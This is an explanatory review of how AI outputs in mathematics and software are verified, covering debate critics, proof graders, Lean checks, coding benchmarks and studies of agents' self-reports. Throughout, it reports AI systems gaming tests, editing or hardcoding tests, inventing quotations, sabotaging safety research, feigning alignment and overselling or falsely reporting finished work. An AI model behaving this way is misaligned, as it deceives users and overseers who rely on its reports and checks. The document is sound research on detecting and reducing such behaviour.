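### Adding a critic

In Kenton and colleagues' version of debate, the same model writes a solution as the solver and then a critique of it as the critic. The judge reads both before voting. The solver's reward is r, the share of votes for the solution, and the critic's is 1 − r. With six of eight votes in favour, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The solver can no longer rely on the judge to miss a mistake, because the critic gets a higher reward by pointing it out.

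| Source of the reward | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. It also kept accuracy roughly steady after the peak instead of letting it fall, which is more useful because a developer without an answer key couldn't have located the peaks in the table.

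The two-point difference comes from three runs with the judge alone and four with a critic. The statistical analysis also treats several answers to the same question as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. For the debate runs, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver. At any step, the solver had therefore been optimized less than in the runs without a critic, which may explain some of its stability.

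Debate also gives the critic a reason to mislead the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's arguments grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized any excess. These limits stopped the critic from dominating but left it less room to explain a subtle error.

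Even with the limit, the critic rarely conceded late in training. Its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded it for attacking them. Some of its objections pointed out steps that the solver had skipped. Others were quibbles, such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers, and these seldom won a majority of the votes.

The critic behaved worse when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply to the critique raised accuracy almost to the level that debate had reached with the normal judge. A reply made no difference with the normal judge.

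In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), the critic did exploit the judge. It learned to condemn solutions harshly whether or not they were right, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the results differed because Wells and colleagues used mostly problems their model could already solve, and therefore set a tight limit on its reasoning.

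The solver's accuracy still rose in that experiment. This is possible because the update compares solutions to the same problem. If correct solutions get 30% of the votes and wrong ones get 10%, training still favours the correct ones, even though the judge usually rejects them. A hostile critic mainly leads the judge to reject correct solutions, which tends to do less damage in training than accepting wrong ones.

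*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. The paper tested five pairings of models and tasks, using programming problems and abstract puzzles. Debate improved the judge's classification score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and gave no benefit in the other two.

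The second condition may be harder to meet. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to classify solutions well when they trained it with the answer key, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the right verdict.

An earlier method trained the judge as well. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a small model to predict whether solutions were correct. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the small model accepted and a "sneaky" prover for wrong ones it accepted. Over repeated rounds, the small model became harder to fool. People with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, but less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. The method needs known answers, and it produces a model that is good at misleading people along with one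 whose solutions are easy to check.

### Right answers and valid proofs

All of these experiments measured whether the final answer was right. As Kenton and colleagues point out, this makes the judge's task odd. A flawed argument can still reach the right number, so a judge that finds a flaw can't conclude that the answer is wrong and may have to solve the problem itself.

Many mathematical problems also ask for a proof of a given statement, so there is no final answer to compare. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) evaluated full written proofs by 11 reasoning models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. It found serious weaknesses in the proofs, even though reasoning models were already doing very well in competitions that mark only the answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adds that models trained on final answers are also poor at checking proofs and often pass ones with obvious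 logical errors.

Shao and colleagues trained a model to grade proofs and then used its grades as a reward. Experts first scored a sample of proofs as complete (1), sound apart from minor errors or omissions (0.5) or fundamentally flawed (0). The grader's reward was 1 − |its score − the expert's score|, so it could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaw. The researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and multiplied the grader's reward by its rating. The second model's average rating of the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the grader's scores.

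The model that writes the proofs also had to assess its own work. Apart from a formatting check, its reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − proof score|) × quality of the self-assessment

where the grader supplies the proof score. If a proof is fundamentally flawed, a model that reports the flaw accurately earns 0.24, while one that calls the proof complete earns nothing. A complete proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. The model therefore does best by finding and repairing its own mistakes before it submits the proof.

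As the proofs improved, experts needed longer to find the errors. Shao and colleagues then had the grader analyse each proof many times and counted a reported flaw only if most of the follow-up checks confirmed it. They labelled a proof 1 if no flaw was confirmed. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced expert labels entirely. Spot checks showed good agreement with experts, but any error the grader consistently missed would be marked correct in its own training data.

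Experts judged that the finished model, using a large search at test time, had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

### Unanimous graders can still be wrong

A system based on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, trained one of the system's three models with a reward much like DeepSeek's but without the self-assessment. The system wrote hundreds of proofs for each problem, graded them and revised the best. The official graders gave full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6.

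The system's own graders and a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 had both estimated about 32 points. Both overestimates came entirely from Problems 3 and 6. Models from four companies had therefore given too much credit to the same two problems, so using graders from other companies did not catch the error.

Moshkov and colleagues also tested different rules for accepting a proof, using 300 proofs from a set of practice problems. The jury of three outside models decided which proofs were correct. The last column is calculated from the rates in the other two columns and the counts of correct and incorrect proofs among the 300, roughly 123 and 177.

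| Rule for accepting a proof | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Accepted-error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 8 verdicts from the original model | 31.6% | 22.8% | 37% |
| All 8 from the version trained by reinforcement learning | 12.4% | 64.2% | 33% |
| All 8 from the fine-tuned version | 4.5% | 69.1% | 17% |
| All 16 from the two trained versions | 1.1% | 81.3% | 8% |
| At least 14 of those 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% | 38% |

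The competition system required all 16 verdicts to be favorable. Wrongly rejecting a proof only delayed the search, since the proof could still be revised, but wrongly accepting one could end the search with a bad proof. The set contains unusually many difficult, high-scoring proofs, so the shares don't apply to the system's output as a whole.

The jury gave full marks to 23 of the 25 proofs that the strictest rule accepted. One of the other two had a minor formal gap. The other scored 0 because it relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample disproved its conclusion. All three Nemotron models had given that proof full marks in all eight of their verdicts, so requiring more agreement among them would not have excluded it.

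Human graders also disagree, but they agree with each other more than models agree with them. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts grade 48 of the altered solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their agreement scored 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, higher than any of the 20 models tested. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the mistakes models make, so the ranking could differ on proofs written by models.

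### What a formal proof settles

Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and from results already proved, so a persuasive but invalid argument doesn't pass. Most authors build on Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis says where a certain function takes the value zero, which is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on four grounds:

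1. The formal statement is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's library with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. The Lean kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

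The checkers ran on an exported copy, so malicious code in the original files could not have affected the result.

Nobody had to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to confirm it. *黎曼猜想证明获认证* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai, says the proof would fill an estimated 250,000 pages or more as ordinary mathematics, while Alpöge's published explanation runs to a few pages. The proof is correct, but much of its usefulness to mathematicians depends on extracting its ideas.

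The independent checkers matter because Lean itself has had bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since fixed, that made a very short bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appear to have been checked. Another bug let the `apply?` command report success when the kernel had not properly verified the result. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that this bug affected at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean. If the same bug is present during reinforcement learning, the model earns a reward for triggering it.

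### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

The first item on the Riemann list is the one the kernel can't check. Someone has to decide whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. This is often harder than it looks, because Lean's conventions differ from ordinary ones. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 and division by zero both give 0. A formal statement can therefore look right but be false, or much easier to prove than the original.

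Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five widely used sets of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. For 398 of them, the program could certify the fault, for example by finding a counterexample. The versions overlap and some of the uncertified warnings are false alarms, so these figures don't give an error rate.

One problem concerns whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. The source gives the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x, but x and u are swapped, and the left side should be u + x√3. For x = 1 and y = 4, u is 2, so the correct left side is 2 + √3, but the source's formula gives 1 + 2√3, which isn't a power of 2 + √3. The Lean version has the same mistake and also omits the definition of u, so no valid proof exists.

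Another problem had the opposite fault. It required N to be the smallest period of a sequence by saying that no smaller number was a period. But zero is smaller than N, and every sequence repeats after zero steps, so the condition contradicted itself. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a model could pass without doing the intended mathematics.

Attempts to prove or disprove a statement can expose these faults. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open problems. Its maintainers have corrected 291 mistranslations, and in at least 83% of these the original statement was clear and accurate. The maintainers regularly run automatic provers on the collection, and people who inspect the results mostly find wrong statements. A surprisingly easy proof of an open problem is therefore a good reason to reread the formal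 version.

Some errors don't affect the result. For instance, the collection's version of Erdős Problem 124 mistakenly included an extra assumption, but the proof by the AI system Aristotle didn't use it.

Small audits of machine translation into formal mathematics have given mixed results. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a researcher compared seven model-written formal statements with the research papers they came from. Four were faithful. Of the other three, one left a central definition unfinished, one stated only half of an equivalence and one made a probability question trivial. The researchers had chosen the model for its performance on the papers behind the four faithful statements, so the audit probably overstates its accuracy. In *M2F* (2026), an expert checked every textbook theorem used in one evaluation and found none that needed changing. *M2F* still doesn't rely on model reviewers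 to confirm a translation, because they may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it.

The safest approach is to agree on the formal statement before anyone has a proof, as Mathlib did for the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI did the same in 2026 for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. It used the statement already in the *Formal Conjectures* collection and changed only technical details such as notation.

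Readers still have to know which statement was proved. The official Millennium Prize problem lists four alternatives, and according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI proved C and D, which allow an outside force to act on the fluid. In OpenAI's result, a smooth fluid that starts at rest develops a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, in finite time. Without an outside force, a fluid at rest would stay at rest, so the proof leaves open whether a moving fluid can develop a singularity without one.

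## Software: passing the tests and meeting the specification

Suppose a model has to write a function that returns "true" for leap years and "false" for other years. The tests check 2000, 2023, 2024 and 2025. A program that returns "true" only for 2000 and 2024 passes every test. So does a program that returns "true" for every multiple of 4, which is correct from 1901 to 2099 but wrong for 1900 and 2100.

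The first program is wrong about almost a quarter of the years from 1901 to 2099, so testing ten more years picked at random from that range would expose it about 93% of the time. No test from that range would expose the second program. If an error affects a fraction f of inputs, the probability that n random tests all miss it is (1 − f)ⁿ. For an error that affects one input in a hundred, the probability that 59 random tests all miss it is 55%.

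Developers can only aim tests at errors they have thought of. Tests also seldom measure how easy the code will be to maintain or how well it fits the existing codebase.

### Features that work only one at a time

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how far visible tests overstate the quality of a program. They gave 30 tasks to coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands. The tasks ranged from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000.

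Each task has a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests that the agent can run while it works. These tests check one feature at a time. A hidden set, averaging 93 tests, checks the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test may need all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and a reference program passes both sets. The gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden tests.

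Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored 43–48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates tended to be larger for larger programs. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. At the 90th percentile, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, although size explained only a fifth of the variation.

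In one run, an agent that was supposed to write a C compiler stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a table. The result passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search discarded the real compiler because it kept whichever candidate did best on the visible tests.

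Deliberate shortcuts like this were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature and the parts didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden test results reward hacking, but much of it looks like unfinished engineering. The hidden tests are harder, so an incomplete program written without deliberate shortcuts will usually have a gap too, as the real compiler did. Either way, the program passes the visible tests without meeting the specification.

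Adding combined tests to the visible set cut the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but increased it on the C compiler by 25 points and barely changed it on several other tasks. Longer searches didn't close the gap. An earlier version of the study had agents speed up code for graphics processors and then measured whether whole training jobs ran faster. The gap between apparent and real success grew from 26 points after 10 steps to 58 after 100.

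Human supervision doesn't make up for a missing kind of test. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under continuous supervision, and it passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs, which checks only that valid programs work. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all its failures involved invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that gives three arguments to a function with two parameters.

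SpecBench evaluates finished models, so it can't show which training stage produced the shortcuts. But Zhao and colleagues cite Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), in which reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%.

### Tests that contradict the specification

An agent that fails SpecBench's hidden tests may still have tried to meet the specification. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this ambiguity by altering test suites so that any program that passes must violate the specification.

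The study used 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in open-source projects, and 103 shorter problems from LiveCodeBench. In the one-off version of a task, one test expects the wrong result, such as 3 where the specification implies 2. In the conflicting version, the suite contains both the correct test and one that contradicts it. Agents had instructions to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed had broken its instructions.

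GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench. The table gives pass rates on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where the ideal score is zero.

| Model | Strict instructions | Looser instructions | Strict instructions and a formal way to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 66% | 9% |
| o3 | 49% | – | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 55% | – |

In the last column, agents could ask for human help, which ended the task. This option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less than it helped the two OpenAI models.

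Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that recognized particular tests or behaved inconsistently to satisfy contradictory ones. Making the tests read-only therefore helped most with Claude. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks.

The wording of the instructions mattered most on the short problems. Switching from the loosest instructions to the strictest cut GPT-5's rate on the conflicting version from 92% to 1%, and o3's from over 85% to 33%. The wording made no significant difference to scores on the original problems, so a developer who looked only at those would have no reason to prefer the stricter wording.

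Zhong and colleagues also had Claude models read the transcripts and look for cheating. The models caught 86–89% of the cases on the short problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case they missed, an agent was supposed to replace some outdated settings. It kept giving them priority, as the altered test required, and described this as backward compatibility.

More capable models generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench, whereas Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models. These findings are compatible because a sufficiently capable model can pass all of SpecBench's tests by writing the program properly. On ImpossibleBench, a model can pass only by breaking the instructions, and more capable models can more easily find a way to do so. However, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7, which suggests that training can reduce cheating.

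These figures come from tests that 2025 models could pass only by cheating, so they don't measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which many models can pass without breaking any rules.

### What maintainers would merge

A patch can fix a bug and still need work before the project's maintainers will merge it into the main codebase. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has twice compared test results with this standard.

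The first comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 patches by hand and found none that was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one got the core function wrong. Apart from errors in the core function, these problems were about as common in patches that failed the tests, so passing was little evidence of quality in other respects. METR estimated that the four patches would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, on tasks that took the maintainers 1.3 hours.

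In a larger comparison, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 patches from five models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among reviewers.

The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers approved only 68% of a set of human-written patches that the projects had merged. METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so an approval rate of 34% became 50%. The models' test scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than their merge scores with this adjustment, and 35 points higher without it.

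Some rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, and others were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4's merge rate was hardly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many patches that would have failed the tests with the earlier model now failed only on code quality.

The comparison put the models at a disadvantage because they had one attempt and no chance to respond to a review. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the remaining problems. It also found that merge scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference was not statistically significant when METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release.

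The newest model in METR's comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, tests more recent models against criteria that open-source maintainers set for code they would merge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These are rubric scores on difficult tasks, not the share of patches that maintainers would merge.

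A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero, so minor strengths can't make up for a serious fault the way they could in the medical rubrics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an earlier version also gave zero to runs where the agent looked up the solution online. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that the benchmark's grading accepts bad solutions 81% less often than that of SWE-Bench Pro, another widely used test.

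Maintainers reported different experiences in late 2026. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, writes that the database project Apache DataFusion still gets a lot of AI code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem or treats a symptom. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, reports that AI fixes to his terminal software went from mostly wrong to roughly right within a year. Who submits the code may explain part of the difference. Lamb suspects that most of DataFusion's new contributors used short prompts and barely reviewed the results, and one account sent twelve patches in under three hours.

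### Four rewards for coding agents

Alibaba's Qwen team tried four kinds of reward for coding agents in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). Each covers something that the others miss.

The first is a test suite taken from a real project. Such tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI points out that developers often write them to check one specific change, so they may reject other valid solutions. The Qwen team found training tasks whose tests were unrelated to the instructions, or required solutions to repeat a spelling mistake from the original code. A model trained on such tasks could learn to satisfy the tests rather than follow the instructions, the behaviour ImpossibleBench measures.

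The team removed these tasks by having an agent judge whether each task's instructions were clear and its tests matched them. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

Filtering doesn't stop an agent from passing good tests by a shortcut, such as finding the project's published fix online. So the team added a monitor that reads the agent's whole record of commands, edits and network access, and penalizes shortcuts. After each training interval, another agent searches recent records for new kinds of shortcut to add to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench. The last two rows are calculated from the first two.

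| | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Share of passes with a flagged shortcut | 42% | 1% |

The monitored model passed fewer tasks overall but solved 50% more without a flagged shortcut. Not all the flagged passes were incorrect, since a copied fix may work. But training then rewards looking up answers, which won't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet. The unflagged passes may also include shortcuts that the monitor didn't detect.

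The second reward is for web pages, where tests can't measure appearance. A model judge scored the code and screenshots against a checklist averaging 26 items. Its ranking of eight models correlated with people's at 0.81–0.91, but it agreed with people on only 34–41% of individual comparisons. This is a serious weakness in a reward because training depends on comparing individual answers. With judges that read code and screenshots, the model being trained also learned to write longer and longer code. A judge that clicked through the page in a browser avoided this problem. Using it to select training examples raised a human evaluation score from 78 to 84, though it still can't tell whether an animation feels natural.

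The third reward comes from users. The team collected about 125,000 sessions in which Alibaba's senior engineers worked with a coding assistant, and had a model label each of the engineers' replies as approval, rejection or neither. After the opening requests, 20% of replies were rejections and 3.5% were approvals. The team then trained a model to make approved stretches of work more likely and rejected ones less likely. It scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 28.1% on an internal benchmark, compared with 54.2% and 14.8% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same sessions.

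The Qwen team calls users the most faithful verifiers. The GPT-4o episode is a reason for caution, but these engineers were better placed to judge than someone pressing a thumbs-up button, because they could run the code before replying and react with some hindsight. They still couldn't object to faults they hadn't noticed, and the labelling model sometimes marked their objections as unfair.

The fourth reward is for whole programs written from a description, which can behave in too many ways for a fixed test suite to cover. An evaluating agent turns the description into a checklist, writes its own tests and scores the program. Early versions of the evaluator often read the code without running it, repaired bugs before grading, or excused failed tests. With better instructions, the evaluator picked the best of up to four programs 67% of the time, up from 58%, but even more detailed instructions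 lowered the rate to 60%.

Fine-tuning on about 9,000 programs that this evaluator approved gave a score of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for the same number chosen at random. Training on all 19,000 programs without the evaluator gave 24.8, so the evaluator's main benefit was getting a similar result from about half the data.

The team concludes that developers need to combine these rewards and keep revising them as models improve. No experiment in the paper combines all four, so the size of any joint benefit is unknown.

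Another approach is to prove that code meets its specification for every input. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trained a model using a program verifier's result as the reward, with an integrity audit that could overrule the verifier. On new problems from DafnyBench, a set of programs with formal specifications, the model's success rate rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. Requiring a proof would rule out both faulty leap year programs. But as in mathematics, someone still has to write the right specification, and a proof doesn't make the code easier to maintain.

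### When test-gaming spreads to other behaviour

A model that learns to game tests may also change in ways unrelated to tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They told a pretrained model how to game tests, either in extra training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew could be gamed.

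The model learned to game the tests, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, its scores for several other kinds of misconduct rose sharply, although nobody had trained it in any of them. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about pretending to share its developers' aims. When they had it work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

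Safety training on ordinary chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the test-gaming.

A third remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that gaming the tests is acceptable. The model still gamed them more than 99% of the time, but the other misconduct fell by 75–90%, probably because the model no longer learned to associate gaming tests with breaking rules in general. Anthropic has since used a milder version of the instruction in training Claude.

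Because the researchers supplied the information about exploits and chose vulnerable tasks, their figures don't estimate how common such misconduct is in released models. Inoculation prompting also doesn't make the code correct, so a developer who uses it still needs better tests or a monitor.

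## Agents' reports on their own work

At the end of a task, an agent usually sends the user a summary of what it did. Many users rely on that summary instead of inspecting the work, so a false claim that the task is complete can lead them to accept unfinished work.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, describes several such cases in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026. In one, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code so it could be interrupted partway through a job. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program still used the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and tested nothing. The existing tests passed because they ran the old code. In its summary, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it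 had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

He found that agents mostly skipped the parts of a task that were difficult and hard to check, and almost never expressed doubt about their own work. Telling them to be thorough had little effect. He then made Opus 4.5 go through a checklist and have a second agent review its work. When the reviewer found something missing, the agent sometimes cited time constraints that didn't exist. He also stopped it from exiting until it output a sentence saying it had completed the whole task, and it sometimes did so when the task was incomplete. Reviewers helped, but misleading write-ups fooled some of them, occasionally even when their instructions described the exact kind of cheating to look for.

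This is one researcher's experience, mostly with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Greenblatt often runs agents unattended on very hard tasks, and he expects much less of this behaviour when a user works closely with an agent on ordinary software. He also couldn't always distinguish misreporting from a lack of ability. He gave about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought similar ones would very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about the answer.

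### How often agents oversell

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026 by the AI research lab Transluce, provides a count from real use. Transluce had Claude Opus 5 judge two sets of coding sessions. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected the first set from open-source developers for *SWE-chat*, and the second came from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

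| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions judged for overselling | 4,788 | 3,627 |
| Any overselling | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |

A session counted as overselling if the agent had accurate information available but its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or better tested than the record showed. For example, reporting that the tests passed without having run any counted, unless the agent admitted in the same message that it hadn't run them.

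The 34.7% includes sessions in which the agent's false claim was only about a side issue or was later corrected, so it is not the share of sessions that ended with a false claim of completion. In one mild case, the agent fixed a missing menu link and listed it as "verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent couldn't see it. Transluce considered that case a toss-up.

Severe cases were blatant or had serious consequences. In one, the tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent made up an answer to each question, recorded the answers as the user's decisions and committed the file. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued against every severe verdict before deciding whether to uphold it. The milder verdicts didn't get this check, so the 1.8% figure is better protected against false alarms than the 34.7% figure.

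Both figures may miss much of what Greenblatt complains about. Transluce found it hard to detect misleading omissions, because the judge had to search the whole session for something that wasn't there. For similar reasons, it didn't try to measure how often agents avoided work.

Opus 4.6 accounted for 78% of the SWE-chat sessions and oversold in 34.5% of its sessions, so the behaviour isn't peculiar to Greenblatt's projects. The rates in the two sets differ sixfold, so neither applies to coding agents in general. Opus 4.7, the newest model in the SWE-chat breakdown, oversold in 17.4% of its sessions, but it appeared in only 46, and developers may have used it for different tasks.

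Ordinary sessions rarely have a second measure of success, so another approach is to build a task that has one. One developer gave four models the prompt and test messages for a spam filter and asked for about ten new examples to add to the prompt. Copying the test messages into the prompt would raise the filter's score without making it better at recognizing new spam. Qwen3-coder copied them in 15 of 20 runs and never mentioned it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 11 runs and disclosed it in two. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never copied them. When the developer pointed out the copying and asked for new examples, the model supplied test messages again in five of the 26 cases, once describing them as "genuinely new". The developer didn't rerun the filter, so the test doesn't show how much the copying would have inflated the score.

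### Habit, mistaken belief or pursuit of approval

Greenblatt suspects the behaviour comes from how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in reinforcement learning. If a grader can't easily tell that part of a task is missing, an agent can score higher by skipping that part without saying so than by attempting it and visibly failing. Such training could teach an agent to report success out of habit, to believe too readily that it has succeeded, or to adopt a general strategy of working out what the grader will reward.

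The argument for habit is that models keep overselling when it stops working. A model that was trying to please its user should stop once the user explains that overselling has the opposite effect, but models can often describe the objection accurately and then carry on as before. Greenblatt leans towards a mixture of learned habits and motivated reasoning, without a single aim behind them. However, a completely fixed habit wouldn't explain why his agents used a budget or a hint of time pressure as a reason to stop early.

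Mistaken belief most plausibly explains a false report when one agent takes over from another, because the new agent may repeat claims from a misleading write-up without any sign that they are false. This explanation is less plausible when the agent had direct evidence of failure. When Greenblatt had an agent set up some new machines, the script printed errors, but the agent reported only that the task was done. When asked about it later, the agent readily acknowledged that the script had failed. This doesn't prove that it knowingly misreported, because the question may have prompted it to recheck the output.

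Experiments with DeepSeek v4 Pro found signs both that the model held mistaken beliefs and that it was sensitive to checking. In the most realistic task, the model had to make a dashboard draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked. If it failed, it was supposed to undo its changes and leave the work as a draft. Most models succeeded about one time in three. The automatic checks on submitted work didn't cover speed or appearance, and the model could find this out. In one run it got the time down to 143 milliseconds by spoiling the charts, wrote in its reasoning that the checks wouldn't detect this, and submitted the work with a description that left out the damage. Behavior like this occurred in only 2 of 77 runs.

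The researchers then varied what the model believed. How often it passed off failed work as finished depended on whether it expected oversight, how capable it thought the grader was, and whether partial success earned points. The researchers don't claim that these beliefs explain most such behaviour. In other cases the model concluded that it had probably succeeded, using rough calculations biased toward that conclusion. When it misreported its work, its written reasoning often contained no plan to deceive, only a remark that it would now summarize what it had done, so reading the reasoning often can't show which explanation is right.

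### When the user and the grader want different things

A model that serves its user and a model that pursues its grader's approval behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what a model believes about each party's preferences.

They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For the first copy, the documents stated that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. For the second copy, they stated the reverse. The documents described only the preferences and never how models respond to them, so a model couldn't simply imitate the behaviour. Both copies then wrote code from prompts that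 didn't mention the preferences. The measure of grader-following is

Δ = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(R) = ln(R/(1 − R))

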